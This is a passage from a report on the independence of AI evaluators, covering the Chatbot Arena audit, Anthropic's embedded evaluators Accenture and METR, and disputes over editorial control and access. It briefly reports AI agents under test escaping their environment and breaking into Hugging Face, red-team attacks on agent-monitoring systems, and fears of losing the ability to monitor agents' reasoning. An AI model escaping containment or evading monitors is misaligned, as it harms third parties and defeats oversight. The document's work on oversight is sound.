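Two of the disputed figures depend partly on definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. The revised paper also includes open-weight models, which brings the total to 38.6%. LMArena also objected to the claim that training on Arena data improves performance by 112%, which is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard. LMArena is right that ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge, is not the same as the live site. ArenaHard rankings track Arena rankings closely across ordinary models, but that may not hold for a model trained specifically on such questions.

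The organisers said the sampling is uneven because they show the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give visitors a better experience.

In its reply, Chatbot Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. A developer could still test ten without getting the label. In August 2026 the company, now called Arena, still had the reply on its site, where it described these changes as "preliminary plans". The post was old and had not been edited, so it is little evidence of whether Arena made the changes.

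In their reply, the organisers did not accept the researchers' main recommendation, which was to publish every variant's score and stop developers from withdrawing any. They said they had always published results only for models that the public can use. A smaller step would be to print the number of private variants beside each published score. Readers could then estimate the excess from a table like the one above, and nobody would have to question anonymous models to count the variants.

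### From university project to company

LMSYS, a collaboration of several universities, started Chatbot Arena in 2023, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley later ran it. It became a business soon after the audit. Mexico Business News' *LMArena Hits US$1.7 Billion Valuation After Series A Round* reports a first investment of $100 million in May 2025. In September the company launched its first paid service, AI Evaluations, which measures developers' models using Arena visitors' votes. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), customers also receive samples of the underlying feedback.

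In January 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office led the round, and the other investors included Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins and Lightspeed (LMArena, 2026). The same announcement lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs the company works with. Sales were then running at $30 million a year. By June they had reached $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

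Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a market-research profile, says that labs pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, while the visitors who cast the votes are unpaid. Sacra adds that this ties Arena's growth to how actively the labs test and release models. Arena therefore earns more when developers test more variants before release, the practice that the audit wanted to limit, and would now lose money under a strict cap on private testing.

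This is a serious, openly disclosed conflict of interest of the kind that arises whenever the audited party pays the auditor. There is no public evidence that paying customers get better treatment on the public leaderboard. An outsider could look for such treatment by checking whether a developer's models appear more often, or stay listed longer, after it becomes a customer. That would require the contract dates and the number of paid tests, neither of which is in the company's announcement.

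### Unequal treatment and its possible reasons

The audit is good evidence that developers were treated unequally. Meta had at least twenty private variants on the site while academic labs had none, and the evidence holds up despite reasonable doubts about the attributions. But several explanations would produce the same numbers. The organisers may have favoured large labs in the hope of future business, they may have wanted visitors to try the newest models, or the large labs may have asked more often. Singh and colleagues do not claim to know which is correct, but they suggest that some of the problems built up gradually, through design choices and concessions to large developers.

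The dates fit more than one of these explanations. The company had no paid service when the researchers collected their battles, so it had no sales to protect. But it raised $100 million about two months later, and access to famous unreleased models presumably made the site more attractive to investors.

If the site follows its stated rule, two models of the same age and quality should appear equally often, regardless of who made them. On 15 March 2025, 39 of the program's 154 battles included a private Google variant called "phantom", and 19 included a private Meta variant called "polus". Both were unreleased, so release status does not explain the difference, but phantom may have been newer or better. Repeating such comparisons over many days, with the site's actual sampling settings, would show whether a model's developer affected how often it appeared.

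Even then the motive would remain unknown. An investigator would need to see who asked for private tests, how the organisers answered, and whether anyone linked those answers to money. If a small lab had asked for 27 slots and been refused in the month that Meta got them, the claim of equal access would be false. An email offering an investor or customer extra battles would be direct evidence of a hidden second objective. Such evidence would be in the company's correspondence, and voting on the website can't uncover it.

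The researchers also concealed from the organisers that two of their submissions were the same model, because the test would have been worthless if the organisers had known. During the experiment, Cohere was an ordinary participant with an undeclared purpose, which the organisers could not have recognised from the submissions alone. The researchers then published what they had done, so in this case the motive is known.

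## Accenture and METR at Anthropic: testing an evaluator's independence

The researchers who audited Chatbot Arena looked for unequal treatment after it had happened. An overseer can also examine an evaluator's ties before the work begins to decide whether to trust it. The two evaluators Anthropic chose in autumn 2026 make a good case study because their ties are so different. Accenture, a consulting company, takes money from Anthropic and sells services built on Anthropic's models. METR takes no money from AI companies, but some of its staff used to work for them or have close friends there, and critics trace some of its funding to investors in Anthropic. Nobody has shown that either evaluator has a hidden objective.

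Both appointments follow from an essay of 12 September in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to slow down. He promised to admit embedded evaluators, which are outside organisations with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. He named METR as an example and pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

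### A paid evaluator with a joint business

Anthropic announced Accenture's appointment on 18 September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, an AI company that Accenture had acquired, leads the work. Its staff are to probe the models for flaws, assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Anthropic pays for the work directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic cited the urgency of the work and said funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

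Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but this is a forecast and doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture. Anthropic says the money will build capacity for embedded evaluation, while Accenture describes it in its press release as investment in AI safety, which could include much else.

Accenture and Anthropic were partners before the evaluation deal. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models. Some of those staff are engineers who install Claude in clients' systems, according to TechInformed's *Accenture Anthropic expand Claude partnership with 30000 employee training program*. By the time of the evaluation deal, Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its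 own independent evaluator*. On its website, Accenture offers clients a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity product it launched with Anthropic.

Accenture earns money when businesses trust Claude. If Faculty reported a serious flaw in the model, the report could hurt sales elsewhere in Accenture. Anthropic presents the connection as an advantage because Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. That is a reasonable argument for Accenture's expertise, but it doesn't make Accenture more independent.

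### An unpaid evaluator with close ties

METR's appointment followed on 15 October. Six of its employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic had said in September that METR would fund any such work itself.

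That funding comes mainly from donations. METR's website lists foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, pooled funds, government money from the AI Security Institute, and individuals, including some from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Its *Updates* page records about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026.

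METR does accept a lot of free tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which METR uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

Many of METR's people come from the industry it evaluates. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and runs it, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and the staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff.

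### Where the tests come from

On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets three conditions for independence. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, they should have no other significant commercial business with it, and the evaluator should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings. Accenture does not meet the second condition.

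The Forum also wrote AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed its short testing time. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025. AEF-1 includes checks on the evaluator's ownership and its staff's employment.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy tests independence in appearance, meaning what a reasonable outsider would conclude from the known ties. Under the policy's central test, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, METR must list every potential conflict of the staff on an assessment and what each person contributed. It must then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Independence in fact is actual freedom from influence, and an evaluator can have either kind without the other.

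*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for a whole auditing profession. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, including any shares in the companies they audit. People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. This last proposal is directly relevant here because Anthropic picked both of its evaluators itself.

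Under Anthropic's own published requirements, an evaluator must hold no shares in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's direct funding of Accenture is hard to reconcile with the rule on financial dependence, unless Anthropic means only that an evaluator must be able to survive without the money.

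Most of the people who wrote these tests are evaluators. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, founded the Forum and chairs it through Conrad Stosz. He and three people from METR also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Such overlap is common when a new profession writes its own standards, and the rules may still be good. But the letter's firm prohibitions concern ownership, commercial business and payment, which are problems for Accenture more than for METR. The letter covers friendships, former employers and donors' investments only with a general duty to "disclose and mitigate" conflicts. The reason may be innocent, since few people can evaluate advanced models without having worked with the people who build them. An overseer should still check the weaker rules with particular care.

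### The same tests for both

Public information answers some of the questions about Accenture and METR, and private records could answer others.

| Test | Accenture and Faculty | METR | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A listed company with many shareholders | A nonprofit with a board and no shareholders | Share register, company filings, board members' declarations |
| Share of revenue | Small for Accenture, perhaps large for Faculty | No fees from AI companies | The contract, Faculty's accounts, METR's accounts |
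| Other business | Joint business group, Claude services, Cyber.AI | Free tokens and access | Partnership contracts, token usage records |
| Equity in Anthropic | Anthropic says evaluators must hold none | Anthropic says evaluators must hold none | Anthropic's share register, staff brokerage statements |
| Former and future jobs | Faculty has tested models for other AI developers | Some staff came from Anthropic and its rivals | CVs, signed declarations, Anthropic's hiring records |
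| Personal ties | Little public information | Disclosed in general terms | Signed declarations from both sides |
| Funders' holdings | Its shareholders may also own stakes in AI companies | Critics link some funding to Anthropic's investors | Foundation filings, donors' declarations |
| Payment that depends on findings | None known | None known | The contract and any side letters |

The result of the revenue test depends heavily on which part of Accenture the overseer looks at. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal yearly amounts, which is probably too generous an assumption, Accenture would receive $200 million a year. That is about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue, and losing it would barely affect the company. Faculty is much smaller, so losing the same contract might matter a great deal to its managers. The overseer should therefore calculate the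 share for Faculty and, if possible, for the people whose bonuses depend on the contract.

Public filings won't show how much Anthropic pays Accenture, because a company listed in the United States only has to report customers that supply 10% or more of its revenue, which for Accenture means about $7 billion a year. An overseer would need the evaluation contract and Faculty's internal accounts. The contracts for the joint business matter at least as much as the evaluation fee, because they would show how the partners divide revenue and whether either can withdraw after bad publicity.

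Accenture could try to protect Faculty's judgement with an information barrier, which is a rule or technical limit that keeps what one team learns from reaching others. But Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, is also Accenture's chief technology officer. A barrier between the evaluators and the people selling Claude would be less convincing if both groups reported to him. An overseer could check whether they do from the organisation chart and the written terms of his two jobs.

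METR's free tokens are harder to classify. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are worth cash because they are what the companies sell, and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. This is fair for the tokens METR uses for general research and engineering, which are a subsidy. The tokens METR uses to test Anthropic's models are more like the records a bank opens to its examiner, since an evaluator can't do the job without them. Usage logs could separate the two, and METR could publish the value of each.

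#### Shares and jobs

Before a company lists on a stock exchange, it knows who holds its shares. Anthropic could therefore check its share register against a list of the evaluation team, although the overseer would depend on a record kept by the company under evaluation. In November 2026, when METR published its findings on the pace of development, Anthropic was preparing to list. After a listing, anyone can buy shares through a broker. US rules require investors to disclose stakes above 5% of a listed company's voting shares, but Gyges calls Anthropic a trillion-dollar business, so a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion. An evaluator's holding could be large enough to change their life and still be far below that threshold.

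The practical check is a signed declaration of shareholdings, backed by brokerage statements. It should include spouses' shares and any held through private funds, and former Anthropic employees should state whether they kept any shares when they left. Someone who holds shares through an unnamed relative could still lie without being caught.

Employers, colleagues and public profiles can confirm an evaluator's former jobs, but deciding which jobs matter is harder. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the employment check in AEF-1 misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. In his invented example, Andy leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. During an evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary,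 with equity to match what he gave up.

This example is extreme, but it shows why an overseer should ask about job offers as well as jobs. Anthropic's hiring records would show an application or an offer, and a cooling-off period would prevent an immediate move. Neither would identify an evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic in three years and is reluctant to displease the company.

#### Friends

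Declarations are also the main source on personal ties, and people may leave out a friendship because it seems trivial or a relationship because it is embarrassing. An overseer could ask the evaluation team and the Anthropic staff it reviews to list their ties to each other separately, then compare the lists. This would catch a friendship that only one side declares, but not one that both leave out. The entry log at Constellation would show who was in the building on the same day, but most of those people would have no personal tie.

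METR has been more open about its personal ties to Anthropic than it had to be, so a reader who compares only public statements will think worse of METR than of Accenture. But Accenture has about 799,000 employees, and some of them surely have friends or relatives at Anthropic. The relevant questions are who those employees are and whether they work on the evaluation.

#### Rewards that nobody writes down

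An overseer can read a contract to see whether the fee depends on the result. But an evaluator may also expect the developer to renew the contract, or grant access to the next model, only if the findings are mild. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 cannot address the pressure developers can exert through future access. NPR also describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

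Accenture has more money at stake, since Anthropic, if unhappy, could end both the evaluation and the wider partnership. METR could lose access to much of its best material. Its updates page lists seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and practices between October 2025 and November 2026, compared with three for OpenAI. Fixed terms and public notice of any early termination would reduce the pressure but not remove it, because Anthropic could still decline to renew.

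### The critics' case

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Gyges and Bak-Coleman have made fuller arguments.

Gyges first objects to the friendships, arguing that METR would probably have to step aside if its staff had to be as independent as the law requires accountants to be. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest, as would one whose managers had that sort of history with the client's managers. He also points out that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. He rejects the comparison with bank supervision because a bank supervisor works for the government, whereas Anthropic can send METR away. Anthropic concedes that this parallel is imperfect. The objections about size and bank supervision would apply even to a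 small outside organisation with no personal ties to Anthropic.

Gyges's argument about money starts with Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI. He writes that its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Under its old name, Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team before becoming a separate organisation in 2023. Gyges thinks METR has since mostly cut that tie. But METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but says he cannot prove it.

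Bak-Coleman focuses on the overall pattern more than on any single grant: billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities start evaluation organisations, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with oil money funded their inspectors. He expects defenders to answer that the donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He replies that the problem is the structure and whether the public can trust it, whatever the individuals intend.

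METR's main answer is that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This is relevant to Accenture's kind of conflict, but Gyges and Bak-Coleman object to indirect money. METR's better answers are its rule against donations from frontier companies' employees, its published list of donors, and its promise to disclose in its reports any conflict it could not remove. However, the donor list gives no amounts and ends with "many others". METR also sorts information about its funding and relationships with AI companies into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026), so outsiders may not be able to see all of it.

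### Shared funders and actual influence

The critics have good evidence that some of the same people and money connect METR and Anthropic. For these connections to affect an evaluation, a donor would have to want a particular result, or METR's staff would have to believe that the donor wanted it. Someone at METR would then have to change the work because of it. Neither Gyges nor Bak-Coleman presents evidence of these steps, and Bak-Coleman says his argument does not depend on them.

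The size of the grant also matters. If the $10 million from RAND was part of the $71 million, it made up about 14%, which METR would miss but could survive without. It would be more worrying if several other donors also held large stakes in Anthropic, because METR could then lose most of its income by displeasing people with the same financial interest.

In the United States, private foundations must publish their grants and investments, so an overseer could look up whether a foundation that funds METR also owns shares in an AI company. The public tax return of a charity like METR gives its total donations but can leave out the donors' names. Individuals and private companies publish much less, and a fund that pools many people's money may not know what each of them owns. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR could bring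 some of these stakes to light by asking every large donor for a signed statement of them and publishing the answers.

The RAND grant is easier to investigate than a general suspicion about donors. The overseer would ask for Coefficient's agreement with RAND, the rules of the grant programme, a list of the other applicants, and any messages in which Coefficient staff discussed METR. Evidence that the programme considered several serious applicants would weaken Gyges's theory. An email that named METR before the competition opened would support it, but would show only that Coefficient wanted METR to have the money, possibly because it thinks METR does good work.

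It is also unclear which way such donors would push METR. A person who owns Anthropic shares gains if METR reports that Anthropic is safe. But many of METR's donors give because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and METR warns on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems. A donor who owns shares and fears a catastrophe might want METR to judge Anthropic leniently, to raise alarm about AI in general, or to report accurately.

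### What an unwelcome finding is worth

On 5 November 2026, METR published the review mentioned at the start of this work, together with a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR had received internal data from Anthropic over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, was about twice as fast as a year earlier. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI's contribution to the research was probably the main cause. It warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger.

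Anthropic's own public report, in August, had described a significant speedup from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR could read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

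The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5 and would not have learned that Anthropic thought the figure might already have passed 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". An evaluator that wanted to protect Anthropic could have said nothing about the wording, because almost nobody outside the company would have noticed.

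This is real evidence in METR's favour, but the finding was less unwelcome to Anthropic than it first appears. Amodei had been warning about accelerating progress since September, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and some investors would be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. The criticism of the August wording was embarrassing, but it harmed Anthropic much less than a finding that it should delay a profitable model would have.

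An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how much an evaluator has to lose by publishing a criticism. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that an evaluator protects its client, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that when the evaluator has little to lose, as here, an honest one would publish the criticism 80% of the time and a protective one 40% of the time, perhaps to look independent. Seeing the criticism then halves the odds to 1 to 8, or about 11%. If a protective evaluator had so much to lose that it would publish only 5% of the time, while an honest one still published 80% of the time, the odds would fall to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%.

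METR might also be biased towards alarm, because a report of rapid acceleration would suit an organisation that exists partly to give early warnings. Mowshowitz's account provides some evidence against this. He writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team could still have overinterpreted the surprising data, but they changed their minds in the direction of the data.

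McCandlish said that the November study began well before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them, so it is not a test of the new arrangement. The study also had redactions, which kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and readers can't tell how much of METR's criticism they have seen. For another review, published on 20 October, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions.

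A single critical report also can't show that METR treats all developers alike. Comparing its accounts of two similar exercises would be a better test. In March 2026, METR described how a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. In October, it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a second person from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities. An overseer could select flaws of similar severity from each and ask people who don't know which company is which to judge how harshly METR described them. If METR were consistently gentler with Anthropic, that would be better evidence of influence than information about who funds METR.

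Anthropic's two evaluators, Faculty and METR, could also check each other by studying the same question with the same data, each writing down its conclusion before seeing the other's. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and the Forum's letter recommends that companies embed several organisations and let them explain where they disagree. Faculty might judge Anthropic too leniently to protect sales of Claude, and METR might do so out of friendship. Because these pressures are different, agreement between the two would be stronger evidence than agreement between two nonprofits with the same donors. But both need to keep their access, and if both had been lenient for that reason, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

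## Embedded evaluators: controlling what they see, share and publish

An embedded evaluator with enough access to find problems may learn a valuable secret and pass it to a rival. The developer may also claim to be protecting a secret when it wants to keep an embarrassing finding out of the report. Rules against one risk tend to make the other worse, because a developer that can watch an evaluator, restrict its access and edit its report to prevent leaks can use the same powers to prevent criticism.

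### Anthropic's three tiers of access

Anthropic announced its rules and METR's appointment in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers, with evaluators gaining more access and more freedom to publish as they move up.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report |
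| 2 | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can publicly challenge |
| 3 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | The evaluator, on similar terms to tier 2 |

SecureBio, a tier 1 evaluator, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards, which gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic during the review.

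METR is the only evaluator in tier 3. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's six embedded employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But the six still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures (the models' internal designs). Anthropic considers architectures especially likely to leak, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

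A rival would want those designs, but an architecture can also affect how well people can oversee a model. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets a model think for longer before it writes each piece of its chain of thought. The change seems to make the models more capable and may make their reasoning harder to follow. An evaluator could test for this without seeing the design, by checking whether the written reasoning predicts what the model does. But without the design, it would be harder to know what to test or to say whether the next model is likely to be worse.

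The six also have to keep what they learn from the rest of METR. In February 2026, before the embedded team existed, METR described its general approach, which has six confidentiality levels ranging from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know what a non-public model can do, when METR will test it and which company made it. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows what it is. Only they can see the model's answers, and they work in a private copy of METR's analysis code.

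METR also has new staff practice answering awkward questions and warns them about less obvious slips, such as confirming that METR doesn't have access to one model, which helps a listener work out which model it does have. Codenames are less useful for the embedded team, because Anthropic has announced where the six people work. The team's separation depends mainly on which files and channels their colleagues can open.

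### The dispute over editorial control

Editorial control is the power to decide what a published evaluation says. In September, Anthropic's Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They said the companies feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

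Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

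Neither reply contradicts the report outright. Anthropic denied only that the description fit all of its talks, and the right it reserves over newcomers is a form of editorial control. OpenAI's reply doesn't specify how much it can remove. Reuters saw an existing contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal when one company hires another, but nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential. A developer with no say over the conclusions could therefore still weaken an evaluator's report by refusing to let it publish the supporting evidence.

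Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even when no one says so. The investigation of OpenAI that summer is an example.

### What OpenAI changed in the Hugging Face report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

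*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the researchers also couldn't query the model involved. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

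OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers also edited it for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that OpenAI's feedback had not led them to remove anything else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually received. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

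The researchers admitted this openly, so it is not a hidden objective. But it shows that a developer can influence a report without vetoing anything. A change of emphasis can make a report much less alarming even if every fact stays in. Readers have only the final version, so they can't judge how much the editing mattered here. METR and Redwood could let a trusted third party compare the final version with the draft that OpenAI first saw, and publish that person's opinion of the changes.

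The late transcripts are weaker evidence because OpenAI may have been reluctant to hand them over, or may have had trouble finding them during a crisis. It did provide them when the researchers asked. Internal messages about who chose the first set of transcripts, and why, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had violated its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). In a longer statement on 9 October, OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described (reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).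 It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them they were dismissed over their contact with outside organisations. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI blamed how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies doing so. Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. According to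 her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats to disappear. In an open letter, the three denied being the source of a press report about the designs. They also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

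The public evidence does not settle who is right. Disappearing messages would help someone conceal a leak, but people who handle secrets also use them in case they lose a phone. The three received different explanations, which might suggest a pretext, but OpenAI could also have had different complaints about each. Better evidence would be the rules for contact with METR that applied over the summer, any permission Korbak had to depart from them, and the specific information OpenAI says he mishandled. OpenAI could show all this to an independent reviewer without making it public.

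Whoever is right, other OpenAI employees who talk to evaluators now have to wonder which conversations are safe. Evaluators rely on these employees to tell them what they have missed.

### OpenAI's terms for its assessors

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from outside evaluators. But on 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). OpenAI promised them "deep access" to its models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

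But the terms fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessors' teams.

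Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact information simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

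The confirmation rule is a sensible guard against tips that are mistaken or based on rumour. But it also gives OpenAI the first chance to respond to any tip, and asking for confirmation may reveal who gave it. Apollo's right to report a refusal is therefore an important safeguard, though it won't help if the employee is too worried to speak.

### Limiting what evaluators can see

Under need-to-know access, evaluators receive only the information that their task requires. To apply this rule, a developer has to judge which kinds of access are most dangerous. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, provide a matrix for this, based on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project. They rate a risk as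 high if the access is a main route for the attack, medium if it helps substantially, and low if it helps only indirectly. These are some of their ratings:

| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of its methods | Tampering with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to its questions | Medium | Low | Not applicable |
| The model's internals, to read | High | Medium | Not applicable |
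| The model's internals, to change | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Low |

The matrix rates even someone who can only ask the model questions as a medium theft risk, because a rival can train a copy on the model's answers. The ratings are expert judgements rather than measured rates, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The matrix covers only technical access, so it leaves out what an evaluator overhears at lunch or learns in an interview. For embedded staff, that may include release dates and plans for the next model.

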